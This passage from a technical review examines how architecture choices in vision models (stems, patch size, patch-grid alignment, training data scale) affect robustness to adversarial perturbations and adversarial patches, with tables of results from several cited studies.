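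The widest survey of training data covers a different kind of attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks used no knowledge of the network. They included random changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, pasted objects, natural corruptions and changes of artistic style. The average fooling rate followed

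fooling rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

in percentage points. Each tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by about 3 points, so the formula gives 36% for a training set the size of ImageNet and 23% for 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a fall of 13.4 points. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so the formula for data probably includes some of the effect of size.

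The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. The largest version of DINOv2, which learned without labels from a carefully selected collection of images, had the lowest fooling rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images nearly matched it. The average fooling rate was 34.3% for models that learned from labels, 28.4% for those that learned from images alone, and 27.9% for those trained by comparing examples, often images and captions.

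Zimmerli and colleagues did not search for the worst perturbation of each image, and their changes were plainly visible. A network can do well in such tests and still fail completely against adversarial perturbations of 4/255. The study's results support the view that data and size strongly affect robustness in a broad sense, but they cannot explain why ViT resisted faint perturbations better than ResNet-50 in 2021.

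### Equal against which attack?

The near-ties between the best transformers and convolutional networks were all measured with l-infinity perturbations of 4/255, the same kind and size used in training. Networks that are equally robust to that attack may not be equally robust to l2 or l1 perturbations or to adversarial patches. Even changing only the perturbation size can reverse a ranking. In ARES-Bench, a ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 keeps 41.0% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 46.7% for the ResNet-152 trained at 4/255, but it is the more robust of the two at 8/255.

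## Whether the first layer matters more than attention

The DeiT-S and the ResNet-50 with GELU that Bai and colleagues trained adversarially are about equally robust to l-infinity perturbations of 4/255, but Croce and Hein found that their robustness differs greatly under other attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images. Croce and Hein trained the networks in the last two columns themselves, another ResNet-50 with GELU and a modified ResNet-50. The modified network begins with a patch stem and uses depthwise convolutions, in which each filter takes only one feature as input.

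| Attack | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, retrained | ResNet-50, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 4/255 (used in training) | 35.6% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 44.0% |
| l2, limit 2 | 40.1% | 15.6% | 19.2% | 34.3% |
| l1, limit 75 | 21.7% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 pixels of any colour | 24.5% | 5.7% | 6.6% | 14.5% |
| Adversarial patch, 16 × 16 pixels | 21.4% | 14.5% | 16.3% | 17.1% |
| Frame, two pixels wide | 25.8% | 19.7% | 24.3% | 20.8% |

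DeiT-S keeps more than twice as much accuracy as ResNet-50 under the l2 attack and seven times as much under the l1 attack. The modified ResNet-50 has no attention, but it closes about 70% of the retrained network's gap to DeiT-S under the l2 attack and a little over 40% under the l1 and 100-pixel attacks. The modification hardly helps against adversarial patches, and the modified network does worse against frames.

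Results like these are the basis for the view that robustness depends mainly on how pixels enter a network, and less on whether attention or convolution mixes the features afterwards. The evidence is good for l2 and l1 attacks on small, adversarially trained networks, but much weaker in other settings.

### Three kinds of stem

The stem turns pixels into the grid of positions that the main blocks process. Robustness experiments have compared three kinds of stem, two of which have different sizes in ViT and ConvNeXt.

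| Stem | Layers | Grid it produces | Width of the region behind one position | Do neighbouring regions overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet stem | 7 × 7 convolution, then 3 × 3 max pooling, both with stride 2 | 56 × 56 | 11 pixels | Yes |
| Patch stem, ViT | One 16 × 16 convolution with stride 16 | 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | No |
| Patch stem, ConvNeXt | One 4 × 4 convolution with stride 4 | 56 × 56 | 4 pixels | No |
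| Convolutional stem, ViT | Four 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 2 | 14 × 14 | 31 pixels | Yes |
| Convolutional stem, ConvNeXt | Two 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 2 | 56 × 56 | 7 pixels | Yes |

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window. The convolutional stems have no pooling, but they apply normalisation and GELU after every convolution, so they can compute edges and other local features before the main blocks. A patch stem has only one linear map for this.

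Xiao and colleagues designed the convolutional stem for ViT and found that it made plain training more stable and less sensitive to the choice of optimiser. Singh and colleagues adopted it because adversarial training is harder than plain training, and they designed a shorter version for ConvNeXt. The stem increases computation by 8.1% and parameters by 3.3% in the small ViT. The shorter version increases them by 2.9% and 0.1% in ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt.

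### A patch stem on a ResNet

Croce and Hein also tested the changes that turn ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T, first trying the main ones separately and then adding the rest step by step. Each version had plain training followed by 16 epochs of adversarial training with a single attack step, so the figures are lower than those of fully trained networks. The table shows some of the versions.

| Network | Clean accuracy | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, limit 2 |
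|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| with GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| with wider, depthwise convolutions | 63.0% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| with patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| with patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| with all three changes | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |

The patch stem more than doubled l2 accuracy, while l-infinity accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which is well within sampling error. GELU had little effect by itself but added 6 points of l-infinity accuracy once the patch stem was in place, an interaction that testing one change at a time would not have revealed.

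The patch stem changed l2 accuracy more than anything else in the ablation, but some changes deeper in the network also had sizeable effects. When Croce and Hein made the blocks widen their features in the middle instead of narrowing them, l2 accuracy fell from 39.3% to 28.9%. Removing some activation and normalisation layers then raised it to 37.0%. Layer Scale, a set of learned factors that rescale each block's output, lowered l2 accuracy by 7 points in the finished ConvNeXt-T. Parts of a convolutional network beyond the first layer therefore also affect how well robustness carries over from one attack to another.

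### Removing attention but keeping image patches

Singh and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the stem matters more than attention. They used three networks of similar size: ViT-S (the same architecture as DeiT-S), ConvNeXt-T and isotropic ConvNeXt-S. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S cuts the image into 16-pixel patches, as ViT does, and keeps the same 14 by 14 grid throughout, but it mixes the tokens with depthwise convolutions instead of self-attention. Comparing it with ViT-S comes close to removing attention while keeping the image patches.

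The full training recipe starts with a normally trained network, then trains it adversarially for 300 epochs at 4/255 with heavy augmentation. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

| Network | Stem | Clean accuracy | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patch | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
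| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

With a patch stem, ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt-S differed in accuracy by less than one point under every attack, so replacing attention with convolution made little difference. Replacing the stem raised l2 accuracy by 10 to 13 points in all three networks, and l1 accuracy by about as much. The clean accuracy of ConvNeXt-T barely changed, so better classification in general does not explain the gain.

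Attention may still affect robustness to the attack used in training. With a convolutional stem, ViT-S scores 2.2 points higher than isotropic ConvNeXt-S under l-infinity attacks, about twice the standard error of the difference. But ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, scores higher than both.

The results are less consistent earlier in the recipe. The next table shows l2 accuracy as Singh and colleagues added each ingredient in turn. Each cell gives the accuracy with the patch stem before the arrow and with the convolutional stem after it.

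| Training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 28.9% → 40.2% | 20.8% → 40.0% | 35.5% → 39.2% |
| Plain training first | 42.4% → 42.4% | 38.3% → 46.2% | 34.5% → 47.1% |
| Heavy augmentation as well | 38.1% → 47.8% | 36.5% → 47.2% | 37.3% → 47.1% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 38.0% → 48.4% | 36.6% → 49.2% | 37.5% → 50.4% |

When trained from random weights, ViT-S with a patch stem was nearly 15 points more robust than isotropic ConvNeXt-S with the same stem. Under the l1 attack, its accuracy was 15.1%, compared with 4.0% for ConvNeXt-S. In this setting, attention, or something that accompanies it, protected the network. The lead disappeared when the models had standard pre-training or a convolutional stem.

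The size of the stem's effect also depends heavily on training. In ConvNeXt-T, it fell from 11 points to zero, then rose to 10. Comparing the stems only at the second stage would have suggested that ConvNeXt's stem doesn't affect l2 robustness. Across the table, networks with a convolutional stem range from 39.2% to 50.4%, and those with a patch stem from 20.8% to 42.4%. The convolutional stem gives a decent result with every training recipe, and a good recipe can recover part of the robustness lost with a patch stem.

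### Stride, overlap and kernel size

A convolutional stem differs from a patch stem in several ways. Its windows overlap, it shrinks the image in smaller steps, its kernels are smaller and it has more than one layer. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, tested some of these differences separately. They put different stems on a ResNet-50, trained each version with a fast form of adversarial training, and attacked it on all 50,000 validation images with 10-step PGD at 4/255.

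| Stem | Overlap of neighbouring windows | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet stem, with max pooling | 5 pixels | 30.59% |
| 4 × 4 convolution, stride 4 (patch stem) | None | 31.68% |
| 2 × 2 convolution, stride 2 | None | 31.91% |
| 4 × 4 convolution, stride 3 | 1 pixel | 32.41% |
| 4 × 4 convolution, stride 2 | 2 pixels | 32.83% |
| 4 × 4 convolution, stride 1 | 3 pixels | 33.20% |
| 7 × 7 convolution, stride 2, without max pooling | 5 pixels | 33.08% |

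Accuracy rose steadily as the stride of the 4 × 4 convolution fell from 4 to 1. The total gain of 1.5 points is small but probably real, since repeated runs of the unmodified ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. But a smaller stride also produces a finer grid, so these rows do not isolate the effect of overlap. The two stems with stride 2 and kernels no larger than 4 × 4 produce grids of nearly the same size, and the one with overlapping windows was 0.9 points more accurate.

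The stem contributes modestly to a ResNet's robustness against l-infinity attacks. When Peng and colleagues combined all their improvements, a wider stem without max pooling added 1.0 point, compared with 3.3 points from a better distribution of depth and width and 3.2 from a smoother activation function.

They did not test l2 or l1 attacks, where Singh and colleagues found the large effects. The appendix to *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* compares stems under l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks. The networks in that comparison were adversarially trained for 50 epochs with heavy augmentation. Their initial weights came from training without adversarial examples, except in new stems, where the weights were random.

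| Network | Stem | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 4 × 4, stride 4 (patch stem) | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 7 × 7, stride 4 | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 7 × 7, then 3 × 3, both stride 2 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5 × 5, then 3 × 3, both stride 2 | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3 × 3 twice, both stride 2 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |
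| ViT-S | 16 × 16, stride 16 (patch stem) | 39.2% | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| ViT-S | 3 × 3 four times, all stride 2 | 43.3% | 46.3% | 27.0% |
| ViT-S | 7 × 7 twice, both stride 4 | 40.3% | 46.2% | 32.3% |

In the full recipe, the networks with a convolutional stem had up to 100 additional epochs of plain training, because no trained weights existed for them. This extra training might have explained the main result. In this table, the networks had no additional epochs, and the l2 gain was still about 9 points in both.

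In ConvNeXt-T, only smaller kernels improved l2 accuracy; overlap did not, nor did adding a second layer after a 7 × 7 convolution. But ViT-S did as well under l2 with two 7 × 7 convolutions as with four 3 × 3 ones, and better under l1, so small kernels cannot be the general explanation. The ConvNeXt results also partly reflect the random starting weights. When Singh and colleagues gave the 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 versions plain training first, the difference between them became negligible. They do not explain why robustness carries over to other attacks so well in models with convolutional stems.

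Singh and colleagues also tested InternImage, a convolutional network that already has a convolutional stem, and the results make the effect look less universal. Replacing that stem with a patch stem left l-infinity accuracy at 47.0% and lowered l2 accuracy from 48.5% to 47.2% and l1 accuracy from 25.9% to 24.5%. They count this as further support, but the losses are about a seventh of those in ConvNeXt-T and not much larger than sampling error.

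### Why the old ResNet stem does so badly

Croce and Hein made a ResNet more robust by replacing its overlapping convolutional stem with a patch stem. Singh and colleagues made ViT and ConvNeXt more robust by replacing their patch stems with overlapping convolutions. The results are compatible because the ResNet's original stem differed from the modern convolutional stem that Singh and colleagues added. Under l2 attacks, the ResNet stem seems to be worst, the patch stem better and the modern convolutional stem best, although this order combines experiments on different networks. Peng and colleagues compared all three approaches on one network and found the same order under l-infinity attacks.

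The ResNet stem's weakness is more likely due to its max pooling than to its 7 × 7 convolution. ConvNeXt-T with a 7 × 7 convolution at the front kept 38% to 39% under l2 attack, as much as it did with a patch stem. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a perturbation of the k values in a pooling window has Euclidean length r, their average changes by at most r/√k, but their maximum can change by r. For a 3 × 3 window, the largest possible change in the maximum is three times that in the average.

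ResNet's max-pooling windows overlap, and with a stride of 2, some values belong to four of them. If such a value is the largest in all four, a change to it appears four times in the output. This doubles the Euclidean (l2) length of the change but does not increase the largest change to any single value, which is what the l-infinity norm measures. Max pooling can therefore magnify an l2 perturbation but never an l-infinity one, which would explain why Croce and Hein's patch stem helped so much against l2 attacks but not against l-infinity attacks.

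Some experiments suggest that the pooling may be to blame. Peng and colleagues kept the 7 × 7 convolution, dropped max pooling and gained 2.5 points. Kim and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in ResNet-50s with standard training, and accuracy on images with random noise rose on all five of their datasets, by between 0.7 and 15.8 points. But none of these experiments removed max pooling alone and then applied an l2 attack, and the ResNet stem also differs from the ConvNeXt stems in its normalisation and activation function.

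### The dimensionality-reduction conjecture

Croce and Hein offer a different explanation for the success of the patch stem. They conjecture that it performs a kind of dimensionality reduction on separate groups of pixels, and that this makes l-infinity and l2 perturbations more alike. For any perturbation x of d numbers,

‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖x‖∞

where ‖x‖∞ is the largest single change and ‖x‖₂ the Euclidean length. For a whole image d is 150,528, so the Euclidean length can be anything from 1 to 388 times the largest change. Training against l-infinity perturbations therefore never shows the network the concentrated changes that an l2 attacker can use. If the network effectively responded to only k numbers, the factor of 388 would shrink to √k, and robustness to one kind of perturbation would say more about the other.

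Taken literally, the conjecture does not fit the network it is meant to explain. Each 4×4-pixel patch holds 48 numbers, and ResNet-50's stem produces 64 features, so the patch stem has more outputs than inputs. One could read the conjecture more loosely, as a claim about how few pixels each feature depends on. For d = 48, √d is only about 7.

Other results contradict predictions from both readings. ViT-S compresses each image patch to half as many numbers, while ViT-Base does not compress it. If compression helped, ViT-S's robustness should carry over to l2 attacks better than ViT-Base's. Singh and colleagues measured 37.3% for ViT-S and 52.1% for ViT-Base, both with patch stems and 50 epochs of training. ViT-Base is also a larger model overall, so this comparison alone is not conclusive. But isotropic ConvNeXt-S compresses its image patches just as ViT-S does, and when trained from random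 weights it reached only 20.8%, hardly better than an ordinary ResNet.

The evidence also counts against the looser reading. A 5 × 5 kernel takes 75 input values and a 4 × 4 kernel takes 48, yet in ConvNeXt-T the stem with the 5 × 5 kernel did 6 points better under l2. That stem's windows also overlap, so separate groups of pixels are evidently not necessary. The conjecture may explain part of the ResNet-50 result, but it cannot be the general reason stems matter.

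Easier training is a more promising explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. A convolutional stem may help adversarial training find a good solution regardless of the recipe, as Xiao and colleagues found for plain training. That would explain why its results vary little in the comparison of recipes. It would also mean that the ablations at least partly measure how easily a network can be trained adversarially. *NERO-Net* (2026), which presents an evolutionary method for designing robust convolutional networks, argues that searches for robust architectures often rely on adversarial training, which makes the architecture's own contribution hard to isolate. The same problem applies here, because a stem that makes adversarial training easier is useful but need not make an untrained or plainly trained network any harder to fool.

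### Stems in plainly trained networks

With standard training, convolution in the first layers has sometimes made models more vulnerable to attack, as when Shao and colleagues placed a ResNet in front of ViT-Base. But in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) found a slight benefit when they changed one component of DeiT-Tiny at a time and attacked the model with FGSM.

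| DeiT-Tiny | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with patch stem | 72.2% | 22.3% |
| with convolutional stem | 73.6% | 23.2% |
| with tokens built by merging neighbours, as in T2T-ViT | 74.9% | 25.4% |
| with attention restricted to local windows | 69.1% | 21.0% |
| with a convolution added to each block's MLP | 73.9% | 31.9% |
| with the average of all tokens in place of the class token | 72.4% | 28.4% |

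The stem mattered least in this test. A convolution inside the blocks raised robust accuracy ten times as much as the stem did, and how the network reads out its answer also had a larger effect. FGSM is a weak attack, so Mao and colleagues may have partly measured how well a single gradient step works on each design. Still, the results give no reason to think that the first layer dominates in a network without adversarial training.

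Shao and colleagues blamed the harm on local patterns that an attacker can exploit. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on such patterns, so an adversarially trained network could benefit from the better local features of a convolutional stem without becoming more vulnerable. This would reconcile the two sets of results. Checking this would require training the same network by both methods with each stem, then testing every version against a strong attack.

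Studies of accidental image corruption also disagree about the best stem. In *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2022) enlarged the window behind each token to include pixels from neighbouring patches. They kept the number of tokens the same, which makes this a cleaner test of overlap than changing the stride. With one extra pixel on every side, DeiT-S's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 57.2% to 58.9%. With four extra pixels, the accuracy of Swin's smallest version rose from 51.6% to 56.1%.

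*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* reports gains from the opposite change, replacing the ResNet stem with a patch stem. In a ResNet with depthwise convolutions, a stem with 16-pixel patches raised accuracy on sketches from 29.1% to 32.0% and on images with misleading textures from 10.6% to 17.0%. DeiT-S, trained with the same recipe, scored 29.1% and 16.2%. More elaborate patch stems improved clean accuracy but added little on such images. For random noise, Kim and colleagues recommend large kernels, because a kernel that averages over more pixels cancels more of the noise. In ConvNeXt-T, however, the larger kernels did worse against l2 and l1 attacks, so a stem chosen for its tolerance of noise may not be a good choice against an attacker.

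### Larger networks

Most of the evidence that the stem matters comes from networks with 20 to 30 million parameters. Singh and colleagues also trained larger networks for 50 epochs with heavy augmentation. The table shows how many percentage points each gained from replacing its patch stem with a convolutional stem.

| Network | Parameters | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 million | +4.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
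| ViT-M | 39 million | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ViT-Base | 87 million | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | +1.0 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |

The l2 gain from a convolutional stem shrinks from nearly 10 points to about 2 as the networks grow, and in the larger ViTs the stem seems to lower l1 accuracy slightly. In large networks, robustness transfers quite well to other attacks even with a patch stem. Networks with patch stems can also reach high l-infinity robustness. The two most robust networks in the comparison by Reznik and colleagues, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, are designs that begin with 4-pixel image patches.

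At this size, the rest of the architecture matters more than the stem. After 250 epochs of training with convolutional stems, ViT-Base had 56.3% accuracy under l2 attacks and 32.1% under l1, while ConvNeXt-B had 49.1% and 23.3%. ConvNeXt-B was slightly ahead under l-infinity attacks, with 56.1% to ViT-Base's 54.7%. Attention could explain ViT's lead under l2 and l1, but so could its constant grid of tokens, since ConvNeXt shrinks its grid from stage to stage. Among the three small networks with convolutional stems, isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which keeps a constant grid and has no attention, had the highest l1 accuracy. Singh and colleagues did not train a large isotropic ConvNeXt, the one network that could separate the two explanations.

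## What the patch grid itself does: patch size, alignment and small shifts

A patch stem divides every image into the same grid of squares. The size of the squares sets how many pixels share a token. The position of the grid lines determines whether an adversarial patch falls within one token or spans several, and whether an object still produces the same tokens after it moves by a few pixels. ViTs with coarse grids have mostly resisted faint perturbations slightly better than ViTs with finer ones, but have performed worse on shifted and rotated images.

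### How far one feature of a token can move

Each feature of a token is a weighted sum of the d pixel values in its image patch, plus a position term that the attacker cannot change. For image patches P pixels wide, d is 3P². If an l-infinity attacker may change every value by up to ε, the feature moves by at most

|Σ wᵢδᵢ| ≤ ε · Σ |wᵢ| = ε · ‖w‖₁

where the wᵢ are the feature's weights and the δᵢ the changes to the pixel values. The attacker reaches this limit by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative.

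How the limit grows with patch size depends on the weights. Suppose they are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, a common starting point for training because it gives features a similar typical size whatever the number of inputs. The average absolute weight is then √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.8/√d, so the absolute values of all d weights add up to about 0.8√d.

| Patch width | Pixel values in one image patch | Tokens in a 224-pixel image | Largest change in one feature |
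|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 192 | 784 | 11ε |
| 16 pixels | 768 | 196 | 22ε |
| 32 pixels | 3,072 | 49 | 44ε |

The limit doubles whenever the patch width doubles, but random noise has about the same effect at any width. If every value moves up or down by ε at random, the feature typically moves by about ε, because the squared weights always add up to about 1. The last column therefore also shows how much further an attacker can move the feature than random noise typically does.

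Trained weights don't have to behave this way. A feature that averages an image patch has d weights of 1/d each. These add up to 1 at any patch size, so the feature can't move by more than ε. A feature that responds to a small spot has most of its weights near zero, and the most it can move depends on the size of the spot. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also tend to have similar values, so a smooth filter with small weights can still respond strongly to an ordinary image.

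A coarser grid also has fewer tokens. If a feature shifts by its maximum in all N tokens, the combined shift has a Euclidean length of √N times that maximum, which is about 310ε for all three patch sizes in the table. Larger image patches concentrate the same total change in fewer tokens, but the formula does not show whether the later layers are more sensitive to that. Under an l2 limit, even the single-token bound does not depend on patch width, because a feature with these weights cannot move much further than the Euclidean length of the change inside its image patch.

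### Patch size in trained networks

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger image patches made a network harder to fool in most cases, the opposite of what the random-weight calculation suggests. They used PGD with a limit of 1/255 to attack ViT-Base and ViT-Large models that had patches 16 or 32 pixels wide and were pre-trained on the same three datasets.

| Network and training data | Clean, 16-pixel | Clean, 32-pixel | PGD, 16-pixel | PGD, 32-pixel |
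|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 77.8% | 73.0% | 14.3% | 17.2% |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-21k | 83.4% | 81.1% | 10.3% | 15.9% |
| ViT-Base, JFT-300M | 85.6% | 81.2% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | 75.4% | 71.5% | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet-21k | 85.3% | 81.9% | 16.2% | 24.7% |
| ViT-Large, JFT-300M | 86.4% | 86.7% | 19.7% | 17.6% |

Under the eight-step PGD attack, the network with larger image patches kept more accuracy in five of the six pairs, despite lower clean accuracy in all five. In the sixth pair, the network with smaller patches did better, but the difference is within sampling error. Under the single-step FGSM attack, the networks with larger patches did better in four pairs and worse in two. The networks in each pair share an architecture and training data, so they differ in little besides patch size. But patch size also changes the number of tokens,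 and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Most of these networks took images of 384 by 384 pixels, which the finer grid divides into 576 tokens and the coarser grid into 144, so the finer grid also required about four times as much computation. Another limitation is that the PGD attack was weak.

One possible reason is that larger patches make a network rely more on broad shapes. On pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, the 32-pixel networks classified by shape more often than the 16-pixel networks in all six pairs. For ViT-Large trained on ImageNet-21k, the rate was 58.3% with 32-pixel patches and 48.3% with 16-pixel patches. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that a larger patch preserves more of an object's outline. This would explain the PGD results if networks that rely on shape are harder to fool with faint, fine-grained changes. But ViT-Large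 trained on JFT-300M also relied more on shape with 32-pixel patches, and it was no more robust.

On images with accidental damage (noise, blur, bad weather and digital artefacts), the networks with the finer 16-pixel grid were more accurate in all six pairs, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Much of that lead comes from their higher accuracy on clean images.

The data-scaling survey by Zimmerli and colleagues adds little on this point because its two ViT-Base models differ in both patch size and image width, with 16-pixel patches on 224-pixel-wide images and 32-pixel patches on 384-pixel-wide images. The CLIP models fell short of the survey's trend for training data, and the version with 32-pixel patches fell especially short. Zimmerli and colleagues call that version the smallest architecture and suspect the quality of CLIP's web data. But it has 151 million parameters, slightly more than CLIP's 16-pixel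 version, so its coarse grid may explain the larger shortfall.

### Down to single pixels

Accuracy on ordinary images rises steadily as patches shrink. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained networks with patches from 16 pixels wide down to a single pixel. The table lists some of their ImageNet accuracies.

| Network and image width | 16 pixels | 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels | 1 pixel |
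|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, 64 pixels | 68.2% | 76.9% | 80.1% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| DeiT-Base, 128 pixels | 78.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | not trained |
| Adventurer-Base, 224 pixels | 82.6% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

The 84.6% in the last row comes from Adventurer, a network that turns every pixel of a full-sized image into a token, 50,176 in all. Adventurer uses Mamba instead of self-attention. Mamba passes information along the sequence of tokens, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to their number. Self-attention over 50,176 tokens would need a table of about 2.5 billion weights per head, and Wang and colleagues used attention only up to 4,096 tokens. In *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing*, Ligensa, Pauls and colleagues (2026) report a similar trend in estimating tree height from satellite images, where smaller patches generally gave better predictions.

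Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to large image patches losing information irreversibly, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In DeiT-Base, a token has 768 features and an 8-pixel patch has only 192 values, so the first layer need not lose any information at that size. Yet accuracy kept rising as the patches shrank further. Smaller patches also produce more tokens, and the extra computation per image may account for part of the improvement.

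These results concern accuracy and do not carry over to robustness. For one-pixel tokens with random weights, the limit on how far a feature can move drops to about 1.4ε, which suggests a more robust network. The comparison of 16-pixel and 32-pixel ViTs under PGD suggests the opposite. Attacking a series of networks like those of Wang and colleagues would show which prediction holds.

### Seams in the perturbation

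The boundaries between image patches are visible in the l-infinity perturbations that Bhojanapalli and colleagues computed for ViTs and in the l2 perturbation from Benz and colleagues' stripe experiment.

The patch stem makes such seams likely. If gₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to token k, the gradient with respect to the pixels of image patch k is

∂L/∂xₖ = gₖEᵀ

Within one image patch, the attack therefore follows a mixture of the filters in the matrix E, weighted by gₖ. The next image patch has its own mixture, so the two patterns need not match at the border. In a convolution with overlapping windows, each pixel's gradient adds up contributions from several windows, which softens such seams. The seams result from how gradients travel back to the pixels and are not in themselves a sign of weakness, because a perturbation with a visible grid can be more or less damaging than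 one without.

### Aligned and unaligned adversarial patches

An adversarial patch of 16 by 16 pixels can fill one image patch exactly, or it can cover a quarter of each of four image patches if it is centred where grid lines cross.

Croce and Hein compared the two placements by maximising the margin loss at each of 196 aligned positions and 169 centred on crossings. This loss is the score of the strongest wrong class minus that of the right class, so the attack succeeds when the loss is above zero. On the plainly trained DeiT-S, aligned adversarial patches reached much higher losses than those centred on crossings. Placement made no particular difference on XCiT-S or ResNet-50.

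The table shows the robust accuracies from their adversarial-patch search, split by placement. For ResNet-50, which has no image patches, "aligned" means aligned with the grid that a ViT would use.

| Network | Aligned | Centred on crossings |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, plain training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| XCiT-S, plain training | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 24.7% | 22.5% |
| XCiT-S, adversarial training | 20.4% | 20.1% |
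| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 15.3% | 17.4% |

Both placements fooled DeiT-S on every image, so the higher loss means only that the network was wrong by a larger margin. After adversarial training, the unaligned attack did slightly better on DeiT-S and the aligned one slightly better on ResNet-50, by about two points each. Since ResNet-50 has no patch grid, a difference of that size on DeiT-S is little evidence that alignment matters there. Image content mattered more, and in all the adversarially trained networks the loss was highest where the adversarial patch covered features typical of the object's class.

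Alignment helps an attacker who cannot choose the adversarial patch's position. When Gu and colleagues put the patch at random positions that could straddle several image patches, DeiT-S's fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. ResNet-50's rate in the aligned test was 30.6%, so losing the alignment removes a little under half of the gap between the two networks. The rest must come from something other than the exact fit between adversarial patch and token.

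### Moving the adversarial patch

Gu and colleagues also optimised an adversarial patch at one position and then moved it across the image without changing its pixels. The table gives the fooling rates, as a range where horizontal and vertical shifts gave different results.

| Shift of the adversarial patch | DeiT-S | DeiT-Tiny | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 63.3% | 30.6% |
| 1 pixel along one axis | 0.3% | 2.3–2.5% | 0.1% |
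| 16 pixels along one axis | 8.1–8.4% | 28.4–29.2% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 32 pixels along one axis | 3.9–4.3% | 17.3–18.2% | 0.4–0.5% |
| 16 pixels along both axes | 5.0% | 21.2% | 0.4% |

A one-pixel shift destroys the attack on all three networks, so this fragility is not specific to the patch grid. At a shift of 16 pixels, the adversarial patch again fills exactly one image patch, and part of its effect returns on the transformers but not on the ResNet. Gu and colleagues describe the attack as still highly effective at such positions. That description fits DeiT-Tiny better than DeiT-S, because the attack keeps nearly half of its fooling rate on DeiT-Tiny and about a seventh on DeiT-S.

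Much of this follows from the arithmetic of the patch stem. After a shift of 16 pixels, the same 768 values enter the same matrix E, so the token's content is unchanged and only its position vector and surroundings differ. After a shift of one pixel, 240 of the 256 pixels remain in the same image patch, but each is now multiplied by the weight that previously applied to its neighbour. The weighted sums change almost completely if the adversarial patch looks like fine noise, but would change much less if it consisted of broad, smooth areas.

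An attacker can therefore look for patterns that work at any offset. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a small convolutional network to generate them. (This is not the Shao who led the 2021 comparison.) Each training step pasted a generated pattern at a random position on an image, then adjusted the generator to raise the target network's score for a chosen wrong class. The target network itself stayed unchanged. The result is a single adversarial patch meant to work on all images and at all positions, which is harder than fooling a network on one image at one position.

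| Target network | 48 × 48 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 80 × 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 16-pixel image patches | 6.7% | 69.6% | 97.1% |
| ViT-Large, 16-pixel image patches | 2.7% | 64.3% | 88.7% |
| Swin-Base | 59.5% | 96.8% | 99.6% |

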